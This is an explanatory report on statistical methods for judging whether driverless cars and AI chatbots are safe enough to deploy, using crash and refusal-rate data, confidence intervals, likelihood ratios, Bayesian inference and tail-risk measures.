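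A long list of disqualifying failures makes it more likely that an acceptable system will fail by bad luck. If the system has a 1% chance of committing each listed failure during a test, independently of the others, a list of ten will disqualify it about 10% of the time. A long list can also keep a beneficial fleet off the road. If a fleet would prevent ten serious injuries a year and cause one of a listed type, rejecting it would result in nine more serious injuries a year. Listed failures can also conflict, as when a car can avoid a pedestrian only by swerving towards a cyclist. These problems are a reason to limit the list to severe, irreversible failures that a competent system could have avoided.

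### Tolerable rates

For all other failures, the evaluator needs a benchmark rate, which most commonly comes from human performance. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, but it varies from 0.10 in Phoenix to 0.39 in San Francisco. A car with a rate of 0.20 would have twice as many of these crashes per mile as human drivers in Phoenix, but about half as many as those in San Francisco. The benchmark rate therefore has to come from the roads where the system will operate. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) criticises an earlier UN regulation, No. 157, for using human performance as the baseline without tying it to a specific operating area.

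An average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes a higher standard, the "careful and competent" driver. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence considered this too low for machines that never tire, while others warned that a stricter standard would delay cars that could save lives. The government agrees with the second group. UN rules from June 2026 use a similar standard, according to UN News (2026).

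However, nobody has measured the crash rate of careful and competent drivers. The British draft instead describes them as drivers who control the vehicle well, anticipate hazards, obey traffic rules, interact safely with other road users and adapt to conditions. An examiner can check this behaviour before a car has driven enough miles to reveal its crash rate. The government assumes that cars that pass will also crash less, but only crash data can confirm this.

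The EU suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. At an average speed of 20 miles per hour, that is one death per 200 million miles. At that speed, a fleet exactly at this limit would average about 1.4 deaths over 271 million miles, the distance Waymo has driven. The figure, given in a footnote, is indicative, and manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable. The European Commission left it unchanged when it amended the regulation in March 2026.

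Engineers in other industries start from the harm they are trying to prevent. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives targets for individual safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown. Suppose a chemical plant would have a fatal accident every 10 years without a shutdown system, and its owner will tolerate one every 10,000 years. The shutdown must then fail less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed, which corresponds to the third of the standard's four safety integrity levels. For functions that operate continuously, the fourth and strictest level allows less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Engineers can estimate such rates for hardware that wears out. Software does not wear out, and a design fault is present in every copy from the first day. The standard therefore relies mainly on careful development methods to control such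 faults, and completing a certain number of miles is not enough to qualify a driving program for a safety integrity level.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies the idea of safety significance to problems that have not caused an accident. When its inspectors find a fault at a power plant, they estimate how much it raised the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core, and the result determines a colour:

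| Colour | Increase in the probability of core damage, per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a broken pump adds 5 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of core damage, but the operator repairs it after a tenth of a year. The added probability over that period is 5 in 1,000,000, which is rated white. Nobody runs a significance test, since there are no accidents to count. The method's weak point is the plant model used to calculate the probabilities. Nuclear engineers have refined such models for decades, but developers of driving software and chatbots have nothing as well tested.

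The nuclear regulator also has a much stricter overall goal than road regulators do. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death, whereas a driverless car generally has to match or beat a good driver. Part of the reason is that a robotaxi trip probably replaces a trip by a human driver, which carries the same kind of danger. A regulator should therefore be careful about applying the human benchmark to a system that does something no human was doing before.

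### From a failure rate to a number of failures

For a widely used AI model, the evaluator also needs to know how many failures a given rate would produce. Multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by the number of queries would overstate the total, because a benchmark may consist entirely of harmful requests. Yu and colleagues therefore adjust for how often people make such requests:

expected failures = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries × number of queries.

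They apply the first two factors to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, with refusal rates from one benchmark and shares from a collection of real chatbot conversations. For a million queries, the formula gives:

| Type of request | Requests the model did not refuse | Share of real queries | Expected failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
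| Violence or extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

Yu and colleagues report different results for the last two rows, but those results do not follow from their formula. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the benchmark's and that every answer the model gives is a failure, though some may be harmless. Even so, it shows why refusal rates alone are a poor guide. The model complied with sexual requests about seven times as often as with self-harm requests, but the expected number of failures is about 800 times as high for sexual requests.

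An evaluator can also start with the number of failures that would be tolerable and work backwards to a limit on the failure rate. An operator that handles a million queries a day and will tolerate one severe failure a year needs a failure probability below 1 in 365 million per query. If use grows tenfold, the limit has to become ten times stricter. In their study of teenagers in distress, Yu and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each responded inadequately 12.5% of the time to users describing suicide attempts that caused injury. But they estimated that American teenagers had about 46,200 such conversations a month with the OpenAI model and 2,300 with the Anthropic one, and that the potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times higher. The OpenAI model would therefore find it much harder to meet a limit on the number of failures, even though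 its failure rate was the same.

### The burden of proof

Once a tolerable rate is set, someone has to show whether the system meets it. The imaginary driving company from the first section had one pedestrian collision in 200,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would average 0.2. If the null hypothesis is that its software is no more dangerous than a human driver, p is 0.18 and the company passes. If the null hypothesis is instead that the software is at least twice as dangerous, and the company has to reject it, the company fails, because software exactly twice as dangerous would have one collision or none 94% of the time. The company would have failed even without the collision, because such software would have none 67% of the time. It could have calculated before the test that no result over so few miles would meet this standard.

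Making "unsafe" the null hypothesis changes which mistake the evaluator controls. With a threshold of 0.05, a system as dangerous as the null hypothesis describes has at most a 5% chance of approval. The threshold doesn't limit the chance of rejecting a safe system, which will usually fail a short test. This gives developers a reason to test for longer, but it also delays safe systems, and people may be hurt by human drivers in the meantime.

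How much a developer has to prove depends on the type of test. In a superiority test, the developer must show that the new system is better than the old one. In a non-inferiority test, it must show that the new system is not worse by more than a fixed margin. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 85 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100. Under the Poisson model, and treating the human figure as exact, the 95% interval for the fleet runs from 32% fewer crashes than human drivers to 5% more. The developer has not shown that the fleet is better, since the interval includes zero difference. It would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10%, though, because the interval extends to only 5% more crashes.

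The margin is how much extra harm the evaluator is prepared to risk, so someone has to justify it. Medical researchers face a similar choice when they set the smallest clinically important difference. Tanboga gives the example of a heart trial in which a 5% cut in deaths would not change practice but a 20% cut would. The threshold for harm in such a trial might be a 25% rise in deaths. If a road regulator adopted 25% as its margin, it could approve cars that kill nearly a quarter more people than human drivers do.

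Doctors may accept a margin because a new drug is cheaper or has fewer side effects, and the patients who run the extra risk also get these benefits. Pedestrians get no such benefit from a robotaxi, which is a reason to demand a small margin or superiority. Margins can also accumulate. If each of five software versions is 10% more dangerous than the one before, every update could pass a non-inferiority test against its predecessor, yet the last would be 61% more dangerous than the original. Comparing every version with the same human benchmark prevents this.

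Regulators have mostly placed the burden of proof on manufacturers. The UN rules require them to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. Scanlon and colleagues apply the same principle to crash data, recommending that researchers who cannot remove a bias either test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the automated system look less safe. But the EU's rules also leave manufacturers to define the acceptance criteria. A manufacturer that defines its own criteria should at least have to do so before it sees the results.

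### Choosing the criterion after seeing the results

Suppose a test could reveal 100 types of failure, and an acceptably safe system has a 1% chance of showing each one, independently of the others. The chance that none appears is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the system will show at least one about 63% of the time. A critic can then correctly say that the failure that appeared had only a 1% chance of happening, but the critic would have said the same about any of the other 99.

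Developers can make the same mistake in their own favour. After a test with one death and no other injuries, a company could report only "serious injuries" and truthfully say there were none. It could also choose among types of crash. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 12 intersection crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with an expected 241 for human drivers. They had nine head-on crashes, compared with an expected 13, a difference that is not statistically significant. An admirer or a critic could quote only the comparison that suits them, but Waymo publishes the full breakdown, so readers can see what was left out.

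One remedy is to make the threshold stricter when there are many comparisons. With 100 types of failure, an evaluator can require a p-value below 0.0005 for each, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5%. But this further reduces the power of tests for rare failures, which is already low. It is usually better to name a few main criteria in advance and treat everything else as exploratory. Scanlon and colleagues ask researchers to state a specific question, document their decisions and justify which analyses they did and did not perform.

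No list will include every failure, and AI evaluators especially tend to test for what they already know. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks covered only familiar risks with preset triggers, and just two looked for entirely unforeseen ones. An unlisted failure can still be serious enough to stop a deployment. The evaluator can investigate its cause and test for it again on new data, but should not report its p-value as if someone had predicted the failure. A criterion leaves fewer gaps if it names the harm instead of the mechanism. For example, "any death or serious injury to a person outside the car" covers a collision even if nobody foresaw its cause.

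## What zero, one or a few failures show about the rate

After fixing the criteria, a developer runs the test and usually finds zero, one or two severe failures. Counts this small are compatible with a wide range of failure rates, but an evaluator can calculate the exact limits of that range from the binomial or Poisson model.

### Zero failures

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without failing. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, an analyst looks for the p that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

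(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The Poisson model gives the same result, because the chance of no failures, e^(−μ), falls to about 5% when the expected count μ reaches 3.

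Agent A, which hit nobody in 200 episodes, could therefore have a collision frequency of up to 1.5%. The earlier figure of 1.8% came from a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end and so uses 3.7 instead of 3. If the imaginary driving company had finished its 200,000 miles without hitting anyone, its pedestrian collision rate could still have been as high as 15 per million miles, 15 times the human rate.

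Kaur applies the exact calculation to an AI model that gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, and gets an upper limit of 0.57%, or about one harmful answer in 174 prompts. The limit holds only for requests like those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Real attackers may write prompts more like the benchmark's, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

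### How many miles would be enough?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

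They then asked two harder questions, and repeated all three for injuries and for crashes of any kind:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it is about this high | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
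| A rate below this, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The answers in the second row depend on the number of failures. The relative error of a Poisson count is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so to estimate a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a fleet needs (1.96 / 0.20)², or 96, failures. At the human rate, it would take 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths. This calculation is O'Kelly and colleagues' formula, 1/(p × ε²), multiplied by 1.96² for 95% confidence.

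For the third row, let H be the human rate and λ the fleet's lower rate. The distance is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²,

where 1.645 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% and 0.842 gives the test 80% power. The difference between the rates is in the denominator and is squared, so small improvements are very expensive to prove. If the fleet is only 5% safer than human drivers, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

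The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they are enough only if nobody dies. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and would have none only 22% of the time. If one person died, the fleet would have to drive 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

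The years in these calculations depend on the size of the fleet. In an online discussion among safety engineers, Derek Jones objected that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, not 400. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to show that a car is safe before allowing it on the roads in large numbers, not how to judge its record afterwards. Jones's 100,000 cars could cover the miles only if the public were already sharing the road with them. Strigini compared the problem to certifying a new type of airliner. Regulators know that most large airliners have had low accident rates, but they have to decide whether the new type will be one of the rare exceptions.

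### One failure

For a count of one, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.025 to 5.57 expected events. The lower end is the expected count at which one or more events would have a 2.5% chance, so 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025. The upper end is the expected count at which one event or none would have a 2.5% chance, so e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025. The same method gives limits for other small counts:

| Events observed | Lower limit (expected events) | Upper limit (expected events) |
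|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.69 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 5.57 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7.22 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 8.77 |
| 7 | 2.81 | 14.42 |

Dividing these limits by exposure turns them into rates. The company's one collision in 200,000 miles is an observed rate of 5 per million miles, with an interval from 0.13 to 28. Human drivers have one such collision per million miles, so the cars' true rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to 28 times it. With a single event, the upper limit is always 220 times the lower one, so more miles without another collision would lower both limits but not change the ratio between them.

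One event can still be statistically significant. If the expected number of events at the benchmark rate is μ, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−μ), which is below 5% when μ is less than 0.051. At the human rate, 0.051 events are expected in about 51,000 miles. If the company's car had hit the pedestrian during 50,000 miles of test driving, a one-sided test at the 5% level would have rejected the hypothesis that the software was as safe as a human driver.

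### Tempe and Concorde

In March 2018 a car that Uber was testing struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would have 0.051 deaths in about 4.7 million miles. The death is therefore significant evidence against Uber's cars if they had driven less than that in automated mode. The p-value for various possible distances is:

| Miles driven | Deaths expected at the human rate | One-sided p-value |
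|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0.022 | 0.02 |
| 3 million | 0.033 | 0.03 |
| 4.7 million | 0.051 | 0.05 |
| 10 million | 0.109 | 0.10 |
| 20 million | 0.218 | 0.20 |

One death in 3 million miles would be about 31 times the human rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 170 times. The interval includes the human rate even though the one-sided test rejects it at the 5% level, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at each end. An analyst who had not chosen between the test and the interval beforehand could report either result.

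The answer also depends on whose miles count. Someone judging driverless cars in general would include other developers' tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo alone had driven more than 20 million miles by about 2020, and one death in all the developers' combined miles would be unremarkable. The benchmark also matters, because the national rate includes motorways and every kind of victim. A rate for pedestrian deaths alone would be lower and would make Uber's record look worse, though a rate for city streets at night might make it look better.

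Concorde, the supersonic airliner, had its only fatal crash in July 2000, after more than 24 years of passenger service. Suppose the fleet had made about 90,000 flights by then. If comparable airliners had one fatal crash per two million flights, Concorde's expected number would be 0.045 fatal crashes, and its one crash would be statistically significant (p = 0.044). If the comparison rate were one per million flights, the crash would not be significant (p = 0.086).

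On these figures, Concorde's observed rate jumped in a day from zero to 11 fatal crashes per million flights. The 95% interval changed much less, from 0–41 per million flights to 0.3–62. Even with no fatal crashes, 90,000 flights were too few to establish that Concorde was as safe as other airliners.

### Choosing the window after the event

Those p-values overstate the evidence because people calculated them only after a crash. Suppose 14 companies each test their cars over a distance in which human drivers would have 0.05 deaths, and every company's cars are exactly as safe as human drivers. There is a 50% chance that at least one company has a death. An analyst who then examines that company alone will find a significant result, even though its cars are as safe as human drivers. Concorde is likewise one of many types of airliner, and few people would have calculated its crash rate if a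 different type had crashed.

The same bias can arise within a single fleet's record. A fleet that operates for 60 months with 0.02 expected deaths a month has a 70% chance of at least one death. Someone who counts only the month of the death gets p = 0.02, whereas someone who counts all five years gets p = 0.70. A developer can just as easily choose a flattering window by reporting only the miles driven since the last death, which by definition include no deaths.

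Stopping the count at the crash also inflates the estimated rate, because the count includes the crash but none of the safe miles that might follow it. A car that averages one crash per million miles has a 63% chance of crashing before it reaches a million miles. If it does, the rate calculated at the time of the crash will be too high.

An evaluator should therefore fix the fleet and the start and end dates in advance, along with the failure criteria. If nobody did so before a crash, and the company then withdraws its cars, leaving no new miles to test on, the evaluator can at least report the result for several reasonable windows, not just the most striking one.

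### Waymo's record and its benchmarks

A small number of failures is strong evidence of safety when the benchmark predicts many more. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and reported seven crashes in which a pedestrian was hurt, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers. The table above shows that seven observed crashes are compatible with an expected count of 2.8 to 14.4. This puts Waymo's rate between 84% and 97% below the benchmark, if the benchmark is right. Uncertainty in the human crash count barely changes that range, because human drivers cover billions of miles in the same cities.

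Waymo says it has driven too few miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, so it doesn't report them separately. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of their target of 275 million miles, and any death would make the target much higher. The reduction in deaths and serious injuries combined does not show how much deaths alone have fallen.

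The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Its researchers read the operators' accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this standard in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, which gives the 68% lower crash rate mentioned in the first section, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

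The study is much less conclusive about rarer crashes. Only one of the 64 involved a pedestrian, compared with an expected 4.2. Teoh and colleagues estimate that Waymo's pedestrian crash rate was 0.24 times the human rate, but their interval runs from 0.03 to 1.69. By the exact Poisson method, there would be about an 8% chance of one pedestrian crash or none at the human rate. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but only 1.1 would be expected at the human rate over the same distance, and there would be none a third of the time. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes and is compatible with anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

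As the counts grow, errors in the benchmark begin to matter more than chance. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. Waymo raises its figure by a factor of about 1.5 to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues made neither adjustment, and their San Francisco area includes Oakland and other surrounding places where Waymo did not operate. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from this difference in roads. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below the higher benchmark but only 47% below the lower one. Comparison with the lower benchmark is biased against Waymo, because Waymo's count includes injuries that a human driver might not have reported.

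Both comparisons have other limits:

- Neither fully matches driving conditions. Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, and 48% of its crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes.
- Nearly half the Waymo cars in those crashes had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the apparent gap in injuries per crash between driverless and human-driven cars. This does not affect injuries to pedestrians.
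- Waymo leaves a crash's severity as "unknown" if it cannot obtain the police report in time. With only about three crashes in the serious-injury category, one or two missing reports would matter.
- Teoh and colleagues' judgements about which crashes people would report are subjective. They counted the doubtful cases against Waymo, which makes the estimated benefit smaller.

Both also rely on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other operators do not publish theirs, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

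### Likelihood ratios

A p-value is calculated under only one hypothesis, usually that the system is no worse than the benchmark. An evaluator often wants to compare two, such as an acceptable failure rate and a dangerous one. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. Multiplying the evaluator's odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

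The company would expect 0.2 collisions at the human rate and 0.4 at twice that rate, so its one collision is 1.6 times as probable at the higher rate. The rate that fits the data best is five times the human rate, which makes one collision 2.25 times as probable as it is at the human rate. An evaluator who began with even odds between "as safe as human drivers" and "five times as dangerous" would end with a 69% probability of the second. The collision is therefore some evidence of danger, although the result was not statistically significant.

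Kaur uses the same method for AI models and measures the evidence in bits. One bit doubles or halves the odds, two bits change them by a factor of four, and so on. The two hypotheses are that a model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts, or to half as many, 0.05%. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 = 0.77,

or 0.375 bits in favour of the safer hypothesis. One harmful answer gives a ratio of 1.54, or 0.625 bits in favour of the more dangerous one. Someone who started at 50% would move to 44% after the clean result and to 61% after the single harm. Neither result tells the evaluator much, but the harm counts for more.

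At higher rates the order reverses:

| Result of 520 prompts | 0.1% compared with 0.05% | 1% compared with 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful answers | 0.375 bits for the safer hypothesis | 3.78 bits for the safer hypothesis |
| One harmful answer | 0.625 bits for the more dangerous hypothesis | 2.77 bits for the safer hypothesis |

In 520 prompts, a model that fails 1% of the time would give about five harmful answers, and one that fails 0.5% of the time would give between two and three. One harmful answer is fewer than either rate predicts, so it fits the lower rate better. Zero harmful answers would be stronger evidence for the lower rate, with a likelihood ratio of about 14 to 1. Kaur calculates that, for 520 prompts and a twofold difference between the rates, zero and one harmful answers are equally strong evidence in opposite directions when the higher rate is 0.13%. When the higher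 rate is 0.27%, one harmful answer doesn't favor either rate.

This conclusion concerns only the rate. One reproducible example is almost enough to show that the model can produce a certain dangerous output, while a few hundred prompts without a failure are very little evidence that it can't. A single harmful answer may also be severe enough to rule the model out under criteria fixed beforehand, even if it makes the lower failure rate more likely.

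How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is safe start even, a test with no failures has to shift those odds by a factor of 100. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts when the dangerous rate is 1%, and about 92,000 when it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

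A more revealing test can replace many prompts. Suppose a team of expert attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one complete attempt fails, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 ordinary prompts would raise them at a dangerous rate of 0.1%. If the team would also succeed against 90% of safe models, a failed attempt would provide no evidence. Kaur therefore objects to reporting only how often attacks succeed against unsafe models.

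All these figures assume that the prompts are independent. When a test set contains families of similar prompts, a common correction is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of roughly 2% instead of 0.57%. The correction is approximate, but ignoring the correlation makes a result with no failures look stronger than it is.

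It can even be unclear whether to count prompts or responses. Anthropic reported that Claude 2, a model from 2023, gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts. The exact interval is 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response is therefore unknown, although it matters most to users because they receive single responses.

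### Conservative Bayesian inference

An evaluator needs starting odds to turn a likelihood ratio into a probability. In a full Bayesian analysis, the evaluator assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test and updates these probabilities with the results. When the test produces no failures or only one, the conclusion depends heavily on the initial probabilities, which few people could justify in full.

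Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less input. The evaluator states only a probability that the system meets some engineering goal and a lowest believable failure rate. Infinitely many sets of initial probabilities fit those statements, and the method uses the set that gives the least reassuring answer.

In their main example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the evaluator wants to be 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If no one dies during the test, the worst case is that all the probability is split between two rates, one exactly at the goal and the other just above the human rate. An evaluator who was 90% confident before the test that the cars met the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles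 without a death. An evaluator who was 10% confident starts at 1 to 9 and has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles lies between the two.

The method is much less forgiving after a death. Applying Zhao and colleagues' formula to the same claim gives:

| Starting point | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
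|---|---|---|
| No prior information (Kalra and Paddock's approach) | 275 million | 435 million |
| 90% confidence in the goal | 69 million | about 1.6 billion |
| 10% confidence in the goal | 476 million | about 2 billion |

The jump is so large because the worst case changes. Before the test, the evaluator said only that the cars probably at least met the goal. After a death, the least reassuring reading of that statement is that cars meeting the goal would be almost perfect, with one death per 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate Zhao and colleagues consider believable. A death would then be nearly impossible for such cars, so it is strong evidence that these cars don't meet the goal. Raising the lowest believable rate to one death per 10¹² miles cuts the 1.6 billion to about 900 million. Zhao and colleagues defend the strictness as protection against hidden optimism, but an evaluator using the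 method after a failure should show how much the answer depends on that limit.

The method's greatest weakness is its reliance on initial confidence. A developer that claims to be 90% sure its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs a quarter of the miles that Kalra and Paddock require, so someone has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying it with the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and with evidence about simple backup systems that can bring the car to a stop. Strigini, one of the paper's co-authors, acknowledges that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand. He and Bev Littlewood reached a similar conclusion about airliners in 1993. They found that the flights made before certification added almost nothing to engineers' existing confidence in a claimed accident probability of one in a billion per hour.

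### Software updates

Every calculation so far assumes that the system stays the same. Developers update driving software constantly, and Strigini agrees that this assumption is normally wrong, but he still finds the calculation useful as a best case. If a fleet has driven too few miles to support a claim even when every mile counts, it also has too few when some miles don't count.

Waymo combines all its software versions in one record. It says that splitting up the miles would reduce statistical power, and that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown so quickly. Combining them is a sensible way to measure what the fleet has done so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the next release, because a fault introduced last week would barely affect a rate calculated over 271 million miles. Waymo relies on separate checks to evaluate each release beforehand.

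Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old record an update preserves. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the evaluator with 90% confidence in the goal. The developer then releases version B. The extra miles that version B must drive without a death depend on how sure the evaluator is that it is no more dangerous than version A:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Extra miles without a death |
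|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt about whether version B is no worse than version A adds 19 million miles to the testing required. At 80% confidence, version B needs more miles than version A did, even though the evaluator now has more information. This is because the evaluator's 90% confidence in the goal applied directly to version A, while for version B the evaluator has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse. To keep relying on old miles, developers need strong evidence about what each update changed, such as tests that run both versions through the same situations.

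The same reasoning applies when a fleet moves to a new city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a vehicle has completed 200 test scenarios in its new setting without failing. Without earlier evidence, the evaluator's confidence that the vehicle meets its target is 84.4%. If the vehicle also completed 1,000 scenarios in the old setting without failing, that confidence rises to about 89.9%. Further success in the old setting adds almost nothing, because it cannot settle whether the two settings are alike.

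One response is to start with a small claim and extend it as evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer starts with a small deployment and argues only that it will probably run for a limited period without a failure. If it does, that evidence supports a somewhat larger deployment. This limits the harm from a bad update, although the first people to encounter the cars still face more uncertainty than those who encounter them later.

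After a crash, a developer may repair the software and say that the crash no longer counts, while still citing the safe miles that the old version drove. But if the new version is different enough to discard the crash, the old miles are also much weaker evidence about the new version. If the repair was narrow enough that the old miles still apply, the crash should be counted too, unless the developer can show that the repair removed its cause.

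## Measuring the worst cases instead of the average

A failure rate measures how often a system fails but not how badly. To capture both, some evaluators summarise only the worst results of a test. These summaries give a rare collision much more weight than a mean does, but they depend on the same few failures as the failure rate does, so they cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from small counts.

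### Quantiles, CVaR and the maximum

Let L be the loss in one case, such as the points deducted from a simulated drive, with larger losses being worse. Let τ be the fraction of cases that counts as the tail, such as the worst 5%. The value-at-risk (VaR) is a quantile, the loss that marks where the tail begins:

VaR_τ = the smallest t for which P(L ≤ t) ≥ 1 − τ.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss within the tail. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, give two equivalent formulas:

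CVaR_τ = (1/τ) × ∫₀^τ VaR_u du

CVaR_τ = the minimum over v of [ v + E(max(L − v, 0)) / τ ].

The first formula averages all the quantiles inside the tail. The second takes a threshold v and adds the average excess over it, divided by τ. This sum is smallest when v is the VaR. CVaR equals the mean when τ is 100% and approaches the largest possible loss as τ approaches zero.

To estimate all three from a list of N losses:

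1. Sort the losses from largest to smallest.
2. Multiply N by τ, rounding up if necessary, to get the number of cases in the tail, m.
3. Take the first loss as the maximum.
4. Average the first m losses to get the CVaR.
5. Take the next loss, number m + 1, as the VaR. (If step 2 involved rounding, take number m.)

For example, 20 drives have losses of 60, 20, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The worst 10% is two drives, so the CVaR is (60 + 20)/2 = 40. The VaR is 9, the maximum is 60 and the mean is 7.

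### Why analysts usually prefer CVaR to a quantile

If the worst drive in that list had lost 600 points instead of 60, the CVaR would rise from 40 to 310, but the VaR would still be 9. The VaR is a quantile, so it marks where the tail starts but doesn't measure how bad the results in the tail are.

Quantiles can also make it look dangerous to combine independent risks. Suppose each of two fleets has a 4% chance per month of an accident that causes a loss of 100 units. Each fleet's VaR for the worst 5% of months is zero, because 96% of months have no loss. If the fleets fail independently, the chance of at least one accident in a month is 7.8%, so their combined VaR is 100. An operator with both fleets could therefore report a VaR of zero for each by splitting them into two companies.

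CVaR does not have this problem, because the CVaR of a combined loss is never greater than the sum of the separate CVaRs. This is one of four properties that make a risk measure "coherent". The other three are that larger losses never lower the measured risk, that adding a fixed loss to every case raises the risk by that amount, and that doubling every loss doubles the risk.

| | Expected loss | VaR (worst 5%) | CVaR (worst 5%) |
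|---|---|---|---|
| One fleet | 4 | 0 | 80 |
| Two fleets that fail independently | 8 | 100 | 103 |
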